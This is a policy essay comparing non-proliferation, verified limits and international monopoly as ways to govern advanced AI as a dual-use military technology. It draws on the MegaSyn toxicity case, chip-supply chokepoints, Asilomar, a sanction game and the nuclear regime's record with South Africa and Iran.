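# Governing advanced AI as a dual-use military technology: non-proliferation, verified limits and international monopoly compared

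## The technology, its risks and the options for governing it

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Nuclear fission is the standard example, since it is used in both power stations and warheads. States have tried or proposed three ways of governing such technologies. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, a few states kept their nuclear weapons and worked to stop all others from getting them. Other treaties set limits on every party, including the leading powers, with some means of checking compliance. In 1946 American officials proposed putting atomic energy under the control of a single international body, but they could not win agreement. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) has revived all three ideas because the same family of methods can predict protein structures and identify military targets.

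Software built to discover drugs can also be used to design chemical weapons. In 2021 Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small drug company in Raleigh, North Carolina, to speak about how drug-discovery software might be misused. The company's scientists had not considered this before, its chief executive, Sean Ekins, recounts in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. Their program, MegaSyn, generates molecules and scores them. Normally a molecule gains points for predicted activity against a disease target and loses points for predicted toxicity. For the talk, the scientists made toxicity earn points too and steered the search towards compounds like VX, a nerve agent of which 6 to 10 milligrams can kill a person. In less than six hours MegaSyn produced 40,000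 molecules that met their threshold, including VX, other known chemical weapons and many new molecules predicted to be more toxic than publicly known agents.

The work needed a 2015 Mac, open-source data and a bit of programming, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Fabio Urbina, one of the scientists, told the magazine. The team only predicted the molecules and made none of them, as Tech Policy Press noted, although hundreds of lightly regulated companies around the world sell chemical synthesis to order. Much work would remain to turn a predicted lethal molecule into a weapon that someone can make, store and deliver. Policing the line between medicine and weapons research would still be difficult, because the two differed here by one term in a scoring rule,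 and the work was done on an ordinary computer in an office with no military purpose for an inspector to notice.

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, begin from the same episode and then classify the ways to govern such a technology. They focus on "transformative" AI, which rapidly and irreversibly changes some existing area of social or economic life. They compare technologies by depth and breadth. Nuclear weapons changed warfare profoundly but little else, while early information technology affected most of the economy but for years changed it only mildly. They expect frontier AI to be both deep and broad. They also cite an observation by Henry Kissinger and his co-authors that AI is unusual in being dual-use, easily spread and potentially very destructive all at once, though they note that some biotechnology also fits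 that description.

### What AI is made from

The three main inputs to AI are algorithms, data and compute. Algorithms are the methods by which a program learns, and data are the text, images or measurements it learns from. Compute is the processing power of the specialised chips that developers use to train a model and later to run it. Training produces the model weights, which are the numbers that make up the finished model. Anyone who has a copy of the weights can run the model.

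Algorithms and data are hard to control because they are easy to copy, and theft can go unnoticed because the original stays in place. Many people can also write competitive algorithms. When OpenAI kept the weights of its language model GPT-3 to itself, researchers working with the company Hugging Face built BLOOM, a rival of comparable size, and gave it away. Control is also legally difficult in the United States because software resembles speech, which American courts protect. The United States does classify ideas about nuclear weapons from the moment anyone has them, even someone who never saw a secret document, but Emery-Xu and colleagues note that the constitutional standing of this "born secret" doctrine remains unsettled.

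In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study, Vermeer (2024) describes how the United States tried and failed to hold back cryptographic software with export controls. The algorithms and open-source programs spread anyway, and free-speech concerns made the controls legally doubtful. Vermeer argues that nuclear controls worked better because they focused on things that inspectors and customs officers can find: fissile material, test explosions and missiles. Secrecy about bomb design helped, but leaks were irreversible and a determined state could always repeat the research. He concludes that the nuclear model applies to AI only to the extent that AI has a physical counterpart to fissile material.

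Chips are the obvious candidate for control because they are physical objects that nobody can copy the way they could copy software. They are also expensive in the quantities that matter. Emery-Xu and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute behind many frontier applications cost around 100 million dollars, though that figure is no guide to the price of a leading model in late 2026. Their argument requires only that the cost stay out of reach for most actors. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance, while leading developers keep using more. The entry price for the newest systems can therefore rise even as last year's capabilities come within reach of many more people. Better algorithms also mean that a fixed ceiling on compute will permit a more capable system each year.

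The supply chain behind the chips is narrow in several places:

- Design. Fortune (2024) reported that the American firm Nvidia designed more than 90 per cent of the chips used for AI development.
- Fabrication. Nvidia makes no chips itself. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had, in Fortune's words, "a near-monopoly on physically producing AI chips".
- Lithography. TSMC in turn depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers with light of a very short wavelength, 13.5 nanometres. One company, ASML of the Netherlands, makes them. It still had no competitor in January 2026, on the account in Reuters' *ASML Keeps Lock on EUV Lithography for AI Chip Boom* (2026).

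Arms control scholars call such a step a chokepoint, meaning that production cannot avoid it and somebody can control it. A government with influence over ASML can influence any company that wants to make the most advanced chips, and the United States has used export controls to keep the machines out of China. The concentration of chipmaking in Taiwan is less convenient for governance, because the island is within easy reach of the armed forces of China, which claims it.

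How long the chokepoint lasts depends mostly on China. Citing a single unnamed source, The Straits Times (2026) reports in *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools* that by July 2026 Chinese industry had begun mass production of its own immersion deep-ultraviolet machines, the generation before EUV. EUV machines are much harder to build. Their light source must fire laser pulses at tiny droplets of metal to turn them into plasma hot enough to emit the right light, and the light source is only one part of the machine. At a Shanghai trade fair in 2026, the start-up Langdao Silex exhibited a prototype light source but did not switch it on. *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* (Tom's Hardware) puts its claimed output at just over 15 watts, apparently measured at the plasma. Early machines in one of ASML's recent series had 125 to 150 watts,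 even though this was measured further along the light's path, where less of the light remains. Langdao is expected to need another three to five years to commercialise the source, and a complete lithography machine would take longer. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. The chokepoint therefore looks secure for some years, but it would be unwise to plan on it being permanent.

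Control over chips also has a limit that no export rule can fix. Training a model takes a great deal of compute, but answering one question with it takes very little. Emery-Xu and colleagues contrast training costs in the millions with a running cost of a few cents per use. Far more people can therefore operate an advanced model than could have built it. Chip controls mainly restrict the development of new systems, and they do much less once a model's weights have leaked or its developer has published them.

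The same cost structure also tends to concentrate AI development, which might help governance. A firm that has paid for training can serve one more customer at almost no cost, so large developers have an advantage over small ones. In 2024 rivals could often reproduce a new achievement within months. Emery-Xu and colleagues suspect that this may change if AI starts producing research insights that build on one another, because the leader would then pull further ahead with each round. A wide lead would lengthen the breakout time, the interval between the start of a violation and a decisive capability, giving others longer to react. It would also give the leader a great deal of power.

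### Accident, misuse and structural risk

Accidents are unintended harms, such as a crash caused by a self-driving car, while misuse is intentional, such as releasing a faked video of a candidate to swing an election. Structural risk, which is less familiar, arises when a technology changes people's incentives or surroundings in ways that lead to harm, even if nothing malfunctions and nobody intends it. For example, after OpenAI's ChatGPT became a success, Google said it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept in developing language models. No system had failed at Google and nobody there wished any harm, but a competitor's success had made caution a greater disadvantage.

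The categories overlap. A laboratory that is racing its rivals may train a model on badly filtered data and release a biased product, in which case the harm is an accident but its cause is structural. The MegaSyn case is also hard to classify. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite it as an instance of AI having "accidentally recreated deadly biological agents", but VX is a chemical agent, and the scientists looked for toxic molecules on purpose, as a demonstration. The case belongs under misuse because it showed what a less scrupulous team could do.

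The label matters because it points to a remedy. Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who separated structural risk from the other two in 2019, complained that attention to accidents and misuse leads policymakers to focus on the last link in the causal chain, where they write ethical guidelines for engineers, restrict plainly dangerous products and punish offenders. These measures don't address a race between two companies or two armies in which each side would prefer to go slowly but doesn't dare to. The gravest structural risks that Emery-Xu and colleagues list are of this sort, including a greater danger of war and the erosion of mutual assured destruction, the condition in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. To deal with those risks, governments would have to act earlier in the causal chain and influence one another's behavior.

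### Who enforces, and at what stage

Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager classify possible regimes by who mainly enforces the rules and by the stage of a technology's life at which the rules apply. The stages are development (research and building), proliferation (spread to new holders) and deployment (use). Combining these three stages with three types of enforcer gives nine categories, each with one or two historical precedents.

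| | Subnational: firms and professions | National: states | Supranational: an international body |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Development** | *Asilomar model.* Researchers agree limits on their own work and shun those who break them. Precedents: the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA; ICANN, which coordinates internet names | *National verification.* States cap a technology, enforce the cap at home and retaliate against states that do not. Precedent: the Biological Weapons Convention | *International verification.* An agency monitors development and has authority to ensure compliance. Precedents: the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA); the Chemical Weapons Convention |
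| **Proliferation** | *Publication norms.* Professional bodies decide what knowledge should circulate. Precedent: the Consortium for Monitoring, Technology, and Verification, a group of universities | *Non-proliferation regime.* Holders agree not to spread a technology and use rewards and penalties to contain it. Precedents: the NPT; the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran; the Australia Group, which coordinates export controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons | *International monopoly.* A single actor has exclusive control and deters others from entering. Precedent: the Acheson-Lilienthal proposal of 1946, which failed |
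| **Deployment** | *Soft law.* Experts spread good practice. Precedent: the standards of professional associations | *National standards.* States license, certify or restrict uses. Precedents: the privacy principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries; pledges on first use of weapons of mass destruction; the US standards institute NIST; some arms control | *International regulation.* An organisation makes rules on use, which may pass automatically into domestic law. Precedent: the World Trade Organization |

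The precedents here illustrate forms of governance but don't show that those forms worked. The Biological Weapons Convention is listed under national verification, although the paper acknowledges that the treaty has no verification provisions. The IAEA is listed as the model for an international inspectorate, but its inspections mostly concern states without nuclear weapons. Both examples are better evidence that diplomats have turned to these forms of governance than that great powers have submitted to them.

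Some writers object to using precedents at all. *The AI power paradox* criticizes attempts to force AI into existing frameworks and argues that AI "cannot be governed like any previous technology". Vermeer, more mildly, finds no perfect analogue among nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, but takes a partial lesson from each. The objection is strong against proposals to copy the IAEA almost unchanged. It is weaker against the grid, because even a regime without precedent would need someone to enforce it and a stage at which to apply, so the nine cells would still describe the choice. The objection does weaken any forecast based on precedent alone.

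People who fear a technology more tend to choose a higher row of the table, because they want defence in depth. Rules on use are a single barrier, and if they fail, harm follows. Rules on who may hold the technology add an earlier barrier, and rules on development add a third, earlier still. Someone who thinks AI might end in catastrophe wants all three, while someone who expects large benefits and modest harms will accept only rules on use, since the earlier barriers also hold back useful work. In the nuclear debate, too, those most afraid of the bomb wanted to restrict or ban the means of making it. Rules on AI development are also easier to enforce than rules on use, because far fewer organisations can train an advanced model than can run one.

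The governance a state wants also depends on whether it expects to win the race. Emery-Xu and colleagues compare a state that cannot tell whether it will win or lose to people behind the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, who choose rules without knowing their own place in society. Such a state has reason to favour limits that restrain the race and soften the consequences of losing. As it grows more confident of winning, it will want less governance, or governance that keeps new competitors out. A proposal for early limits can therefore lose support simply because one of its backers has moved ahead.

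Deciding when to regulate a new technology involves a problem known as the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). If regulators act early, they do not yet know what the dangers are and may write rules that miss them. If they wait until the dangers are plain, the technology is already in the hands of people less willing or less able to accept rules. AI makes both problems worse because the technology and the uncertainty about it change so quickly. The chip supply chain roughly limits how long governments can wait, since each advance in Chinese lithography weakens the control they can still exert through it.

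### Four options for the military case

Most of the table concerns companies, professions and civilian users. Where armed forces develop or use AI, Emery-Xu and colleagues consider four arrangements potentially viable, and accept that an eventual regime might combine parts of several. Three come from the proliferation and development rows. The fourth, which they call hegemony, has no cell of its own because their entry for monopoly covers exclusive control that arises either by accident or by design, and these are different enough to deserve separate names.

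- *NPT+* takes the Non-Proliferation Treaty as its pattern: a club of states holds the technology and keeps it from spreading to others. The members also observe norms for its use among themselves, and they compensate the states outside the club, for example with access to the civilian benefits.
- *Verified limits* restrict the development or use of a technology for everyone, the leading powers included, and somebody checks that all parties comply. States may enforce the limits themselves, through technology caps such as a ceiling on training compute, or they may give an international body the power to permit or refuse the activity.
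- *International monopoly* gives one body, which states set up by agreement, exclusive control of the leading edge of the technology. Other actors stay below that edge, and in the ideal version all nations share in what the body produces.
- *Dominance* is exclusive control by one state or firm without the agreement of the others. It could come from economies of scale, from a lead that keeps widening, or from a temporary advantage that its holder uses to shut out rivals for good.

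## Why professional norms and national rules may not hold

Each of these four options would require someone to give up considerable power, so it makes sense to ask first whether a less demanding approach would be enough. Scientists and firms might restrain themselves, or each country might write its own rules and align them with those of friendly countries. Both approaches have worked for civilian technology.

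### The Asilomar conference

The usual model for self-governance is a meeting of biologists at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to discuss recombinant DNA, which is genetic material spliced together from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. The virus could make hamster cells grow uncontrollably, and a colleague telephoned Berg to ask why he wanted to do the experiment. Berg dismissed the worry at first, but he talked it over with friends and dropped the experiment a few months later, as Cobb (2025) recounts in *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*.

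In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking their colleagues to postpone two kinds of experiment until a conference could assess the hazards. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* lists them as adding resistance genes to bacteria that lacked that resistance, and linking animal virus genes to plasmids, the small rings of DNA that bacteria copy. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the moratorium.

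About 150 scientists came to Asilomar, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. The participants agreed, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out four levels of precautions, ranging from laboratory coats and a ban on eating and smoking at work to air locks and showers on the way out. Researchers doing the riskier experiments also had to use bacteria that would struggle to multiply outside the laboratory. The participants put off some work, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens.

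None of this had legal force, but scientists risked losing their funding. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency, paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects. It issued detailed guidelines in 1976 and could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. Legislators proposed stricter controls during the 1970s, but none became law. According to *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025), private companies that took no NIH money followed the guidelines voluntarily.

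Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, counted hundreds of millions of experiments over the following thirty years without a documented hazard to public health. This good record is weak evidence of how self-governance performs against a serious danger, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than many people had feared. Biologists also had to make only a limited sacrifice. Emery-Xu and colleagues stress that the aim was always to let the research proceed within limits, and that biologists would not have accepted tighter ones.

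### The weapons question

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened by telling participants that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", then ruled that subject out of discussion. One working group wanted the conference to call for a treaty against genetically altered microbes for military use, Cobb writes, but the organisers left that statement out. The meeting adopted a vaguer sentence from Berg, that some experiments should not be done with any containment then available. Berg later defended the narrow agenda by saying that the immediate question was whether the planned experiments endangered people's health.

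The Soviet Union had by then decided to use the same techniques for weapons. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the start of the new programme to about 1972. The official documents remain secret, so his evidence comes mostly from scientists and administrators who had worked in the programme's civilian arm. However, President Boris Yeltsin publicly admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had violated the Biological Weapons Convention. A Soviet delegation still attended Asilomar. South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) describes three respected scientists who hid their links to weapons work.

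Soviet biologists had helped start the programme. Their field lagged behind the West's, and Zilinskas argues that they "played the military card" to get genetic engineering into Soviet science. A government can offer scientists laboratories, money and secrecy even when their profession threatens them with disgrace. The convention came into force a month after the conference, but this treaty did not stop the Soviet work either.

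Emery-Xu and colleagues also count the later birth of gene-edited babies among Asilomar's failures. That charge seems weaker, because the participants in 1975 had not tried to settle the ethics of altering human embryos, so nobody broke an Asilomar rule. The case does illustrate the paper's more general point that professional sanctions cannot restrain an expert who works outside the profession's social circle or wants rewards that the profession does not control.

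### The attempt to repeat it for AI

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, brought AI researchers together to discuss which basic principles they could all agree on (*FLI January 2017 Newsletter*, 2017). They produced a list of 23, which TechTarget's *Asilomar AI Principles* describes as guidelines for research and development. Principle 18, for example, calls for avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons.

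Emery-Xu and colleagues judge that the meeting fell short of its predecessor because it adopted no concrete measures to contain risk. The biologists had stopped particular experiments and then specified the kind of laboratory each kind of experiment needed, so a colleague or funder could tell whether someone was complying. It is much harder to tell whether a company is avoiding an arms race. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* similarly argues that, without more openness, the public must trust "technology elites" both to follow the principles and to interpret them. AI also had no single funder on which nearly everyone depended, as the biologists had in the NIH.

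Berg himself doubted in 2004 that the model would work for newer controversies, partly because they involved so much economic self-interest. He was thinking of stem cells and genetically modified crops, but his point about economic self-interest applies at least as strongly to AI.

Norms can still matter. In 1940 the physicist Leó Szilard persuaded Louis Turner not to publish the idea of a plutonium bomb, which might have attracted Germany because it avoided the difficult task of separating isotopes. Thousands of Google employees protested when the company joined a Pentagon project that could improve the targeting of drone strikes. Google let the project lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but withdrew that promise in February 2025. Google and Microsoft also dismissed members of their AI ethics teams as competition intensified. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that self-governance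 works when experts agree on its purpose and when neither profit nor national security outweighs the disapproval of colleagues.

### How large a sanction restraint requires

A simple game shows what "outweighs" means here. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs are invented numbers for how much each developer values the outcome, with A's listed first.

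| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If developer B holds back, developer A gets 3 by holding back too and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both race and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma. A promise to hold back doesn't help, because each developer gains by breaking it.

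Now suppose that somebody imposes a sanction, *s*, on anyone who races. Racing against a restrained rival is then worth 5 − *s* to A, while holding back is worth 3, so A will hold back only if *s* is at least 2. At exactly 2, A is indifferent, and above 2, A does better by holding back whatever B does.

A smaller sanction can be worse than ineffective, because it can leave one developer racing while the other holds back. With a sanction of 1.5, racing against another racer has a payoff of −0.5, so a developer who expects its rival to race will prefer to hold back and get 0. But racing against a restrained rival still has a payoff of 3.5, which is more than the 3 each developer gets if both hold back. The stable outcome in pure strategies (where nobody chooses at random) is therefore that one developer races and the other does not. A weak rule can thus favour whichever developer cares less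 about the penalty.

The sanction also has to allow for the chance of escaping it. If a violator expects to be caught half the time, the penalty must be 4 to give an average cost of 2. If detection is only 10 per cent likely, the penalty must be 20. Secrecy makes restraint expensive to enforce. (If the same rivals meet repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can do some of this work.)

If racing alone is worth 2 instead of 5 and the other payoffs stay the same, a developer whose rival holds back gets 3 by holding back and only 2 by racing, so mutual restraint is stable without any sanction. This is a coordination game. Mutual racing is also stable, since nobody wants to be the only one holding back, so the players need confidence in each other. Common technical standards often work this way, because everyone loses if half the world builds a separate internet. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant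 DNA experiments was arguably closer to this game too, at least among university biologists, because someone who defied it would have gained a few months' lead but angered many colleagues.

Which game describes AI depends largely on how much a lone racer can expect to gain. Someone who thinks a hastily built system would endanger its own maker will expect the gain to be small. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect governments to consider it large, because civilian advances are likely to spread quickly into weapons and a state could turn faster economic growth into power. If they are right, norms won't be enough and someone will have to back them with sanctions.

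### National standards

Emery-Xu and colleagues use the term "national standards" for a system in which specialist officials write the technical rules, governments make them binding, and like-minded countries gradually align their rules. Central bankers in Europe and America have harmonised capital requirements for banks in this way. A country with a large market can also push its standards abroad, as the United States does when it bars airlines that do not meet its safety rules.

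This suits the civilian use of AI. A few countries can begin without a worldwide treaty, although countries without advanced AI may then be left out of the important decisions. Differences between countries are often tolerable, too. If France protects its citizens' privacy and the United States does not, French citizens are still protected.

Firms are also easier to punish than states. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that even governments that lag in technology can impose billion-dollar fines on a company like Google. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks. From August 2026, the European Commission can fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It can also order a provider to withdraw a model from the European market. A firm that expects an early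 lead to transform its business may accept a fine of 3 per cent of turnover, so the loss of European customers is probably the stronger deterrent.

Rules on development are harder to sustain, because a country that restrains its own developers may help those of its rivals. The French company Mistral made this kind of argument when it lobbied European regulators to relax their rules on general-purpose systems. Europe's AI industry trailed well behind those of the United States and China in 2024. Emery-Xu and colleagues caution against blaming regulation for that, but the fear of falling behind can weaken a rule whether or not the fear is justified.

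### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes using trade restrictions to discourage weak regulation. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify jurisdictions rather than individual firms or projects. Participating states would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions. They could also refuse to sell specialised chips and other inputs to those jurisdictions. The design borrows from the international bodies for civil aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

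International sanctions normally suffer from a free-rider problem, because each government would like the others to bear the cost of cutting off trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. A state that kept trading freely with an uncertified country would then risk losing its own certificate, so governments that wanted to avoid enforcing the rules would have to act together. National regulators would inspect firms, which should reduce the risk of an international inspectorate leaking the firms' secrets. States without much regulatory capacity could ask the international organisation to monitor firms for them.

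In the game's terms, exclusion from the market is the sanction, and it could well exceed 2 for a firm that depends on exports. Its size is less certain for a country with a huge domestic market, particularly if other countries rely too heavily on that country's products to refuse them.

The scheme leaves out AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. Trager and colleagues excluded it because they expected the serious risks to appear first in the private sector and thought military arms control, though desirable, would be slower and harder to achieve. A civilian regime might meanwhile test procedures that armed forces could accept later.

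National rules often contain the same gap. The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Some national laws against biological and chemical weapons research exempt government work on countermeasures. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that even without such exemptions, standards are hard to enforce against secretive defence establishments. An army that builds AI for its own use has no export market to lose, and the government that would have to punish it usually ordered the work.

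## How non-proliferation works, and its record

Non-proliferation regimes rely on the fact that a government may want to keep a weapon from everyone else even if it won't restrain its own armed forces. The nuclear regime, on which Emery-Xu and colleagues modelled NPT+, combines denial, compensation and norms of use, although the NPT itself provides only some of these.

### Denial, restraint and compensation

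The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, which were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. These five promise not to pass nuclear weapons on or help anyone else build them. Every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts inspections of its civilian nuclear work.

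The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. A state declares what nuclear material it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors compare the records with the material itself, take samples, and leave seals and cameras to show whether anyone has moved anything between visits. These procedures, called safeguards, are meant to reveal a diversion of material early enough for other governments to react.

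The agency cannot punish anyone. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that its inspectors' findings go to a board of 35 states. Thirteen seats belong to countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's members elect the other 22. If the board believes a state has broken its obligations, it can refer the matter to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Each of the five nuclear-weapon states has a veto there.

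Exporting countries added another barrier after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 containing plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members agree on which goods need an export licence and what conditions a buyer must meet. These controls make it harder for a country to acquire more nuclear material and equipment, while safeguards monitor what it already has.

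Restraint within the club owes much less to the treaty. The NPT contains no rule on when the nuclear powers may use their weapons, only a general duty to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. More specific restraint came from the fear of retaliation, the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, and their bilateral agreements, such as the START treaties, which capped deployed warheads. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that norms of this kind are easier to sustain in a small club because there are few suspects when a member breaks one. Members may also need to disclose only their military doctrines, which they can do without exposing the weapons.

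States that forgo nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. Many also wanted protection, and the United States promised to defend Japan, West Germany and other allies that could have built their own arsenals. Those guarantees come from alliances, not the NPT, so a country without a powerful ally gets only the technical help. That help can also undermine the policy of denial, as the Canadian reactor showed.

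### Unilateral controls, informal groups and treaties

One state can run a non-proliferation regime without anyone else's consent if it controls something that other states need. American export controls on chips work this way because chipmakers abroad depend on design software from the United States. Such a regime lasts only as long as others remain dependent.

Suppliers can also coordinate without a treaty, and have done so in several groups:

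| Group | Began | What its members control |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom (Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls) | 1949, closed 1994 | Strategic exports to communist countries |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1975 | Nuclear materials, equipment and technology |
| Australia Group | 1985 | Ingredients and equipment for chemical and biological weapons |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | Missiles, drones and their components |
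| Wassenaar Arrangement | 1996 | Conventional arms and dual-use goods |

The members of the four surviving groups agree by consensus on common lists of controlled goods, and each government then applies them through its own law. Such groups are relatively easy to start because the countries that cannot buy the goods have no say.

A treaty takes longer to negotiate, but it can bind countries outside the club and help countries reassure one another. A country that admits inspectors can show its neighbours that it isn't building a bomb, whereas export controls show only what a supplier declined to sell. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider such assurances as important as threats and much less appreciated. They also warn that formal treaties have become rare among the major powers. The Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating forum in Geneva, and its predecessors produced a major agreement every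 few years for decades, and then none for more than a quarter of a century.

### Why great powers accept it

Non-proliferation preserves the leading states' position, while most other forms of arms control would weaken it. It also places the burden of inspection mainly on other countries. Customs officers can track goods across a border without anyone entering a leading state's laboratories.

Cheating is also less dangerous to the nuclear states under non-proliferation than under mutual disarmament. If the United States and the Soviet Union had both disarmed and one had hidden a few bombs, the cheat would have gained a decisive advantage. If a tenth state acquires the bomb, the other nine still have theirs. They can therefore tolerate monitoring that would be far too unreliable for mutual disarmament.

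That argument concerns the global balance of power, but a tenth nuclear-armed state might matter a great deal to its neighbours, which helps explain why Israel went to war over Iran's nuclear programme in 2025. Great powers care too, because even a small nuclear arsenal can deter them from intervening in a region. The political scientist Matthew Kroenig finds that great powers are more likely than other states to resist proliferation, even by their allies.

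### How the regime wears down

Restrictions on dual-use goods deprive excluded countries of useful technology and exporting firms of customers, so both press for looser rules. Their case becomes more persuasive as the danger recedes, and Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that a regime may need more maintenance when catastrophe seems less likely.

During the Cold War, any member of the export-control group CoCom could veto another member's proposed sale to a communist country. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the group's purpose, and its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, leaves each government to decide on its own exports. Wassenaar also admitted Russia, one of the countries whose purchases CoCom was meant to restrict.

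The European Commission's *White Paper on Export Controls* (2024) cites reports that Russia had blocked important controls on emerging technologies at Wassenaar and was obstructing new controls in the nuclear and missile groups. Mondaq's *EU updates dual use export control list* dates Russia's consistent vetoes of additions to the Wassenaar list from its invasion of Ukraine in 2022. This evidence makes it hard to accept Emery-Xu and colleagues' 2024 statement that Wassenaar was "generally regarded as very successful".

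The European Union worked around the veto. Its member states accepted commitments among themselves in May 2025 and added items to the EU's own control list, including quantum computers and very powerful chips. They added more in November 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The same update brought in changes that the international groups had agreed, several of which relaxed existing limits. Rechargeable battery cells, for instance, now need a licence only above 500 watt-hours per kilogram, up from 350. But the Australia Group, to which Russia does not belong, significantly tightened controls on automated DNA synthesisers, which now cover machines that build chains of more than 500 bases, down from 1,500. The consensus rule had not prevented all agreement, but it let one member protect the technologies it cared about from new controls, and the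 others had to proceed with lists that no longer matched.

Great powers also make exceptions for their allies. In the 1980s the United States continued to aid Pakistan, which was developing a nuclear bomb, because it wanted Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Emery-Xu and colleagues consider the temptation to make such exceptions especially damaging because the regime depends on those powers to enforce it.

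A great power can also fail to keep its promises. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in exchange for assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. Emery-Xu and colleagues say Ukraine may press for advanced weapons technology as the old security structure weakens.

### South Africa and Iran

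Even a determined club may fail to notice a violation. Outsiders suspected that South Africa was developing nuclear weapons, but they could neither confirm the weapons nor prevent them. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in the Kalahari desert, and pressure from several governments led South Africa to abandon its preparations there. Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore go too far in citing South Africa as a state that developed nuclear weapons "entirely undetected". But it did go on to build six weapons, and the public learned of them only in 1993, when President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had already dismantled them. The IAEA had no general right to inspect the country's nuclear facilities while it was building the bombs, because South Africa did not join the NPT until 1991.

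Wasil and colleagues recount that Iran began a secret effort called the Amad Plan in the late 1990s, and that an exiled opposition group exposed the work in 2002. Iran was a party to the treaty throughout. Inspectors investigated after the exposure and found Iran in violation of its obligations. They could establish a great deal once they knew where to look, but they relied on the opposition group for that information.

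The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions with Russian and Chinese support. In a 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its programme and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The deal capped enrichment at 3.67 per cent. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of the heavier uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. At 3.67 per cent enrichment there are 26, and at 60 per cent there is less than one. By that point most of the uranium-238 has been removed, so little further enrichment is needed to reach weapons grade, which is about 90 per cent.

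The United States left the deal in 2018 and then reimposed sanctions, arguing that the deal restricted Iran's nuclear programme too little and ignored Iran's missiles and its part in regional conflicts. According to IAEA reports, Iran kept to the terms at first but reduced its compliance as the sanctions intensified. Inspection was working when the deal lost another of its parts, the sanctions relief that compensated Iran.

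The IAEA estimated that by June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent. At 60 per cent, the stock would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency counts 25 kilograms as enough for one bomb, so the stock would be enough for ten after further enrichment. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance because it had not explained traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month.

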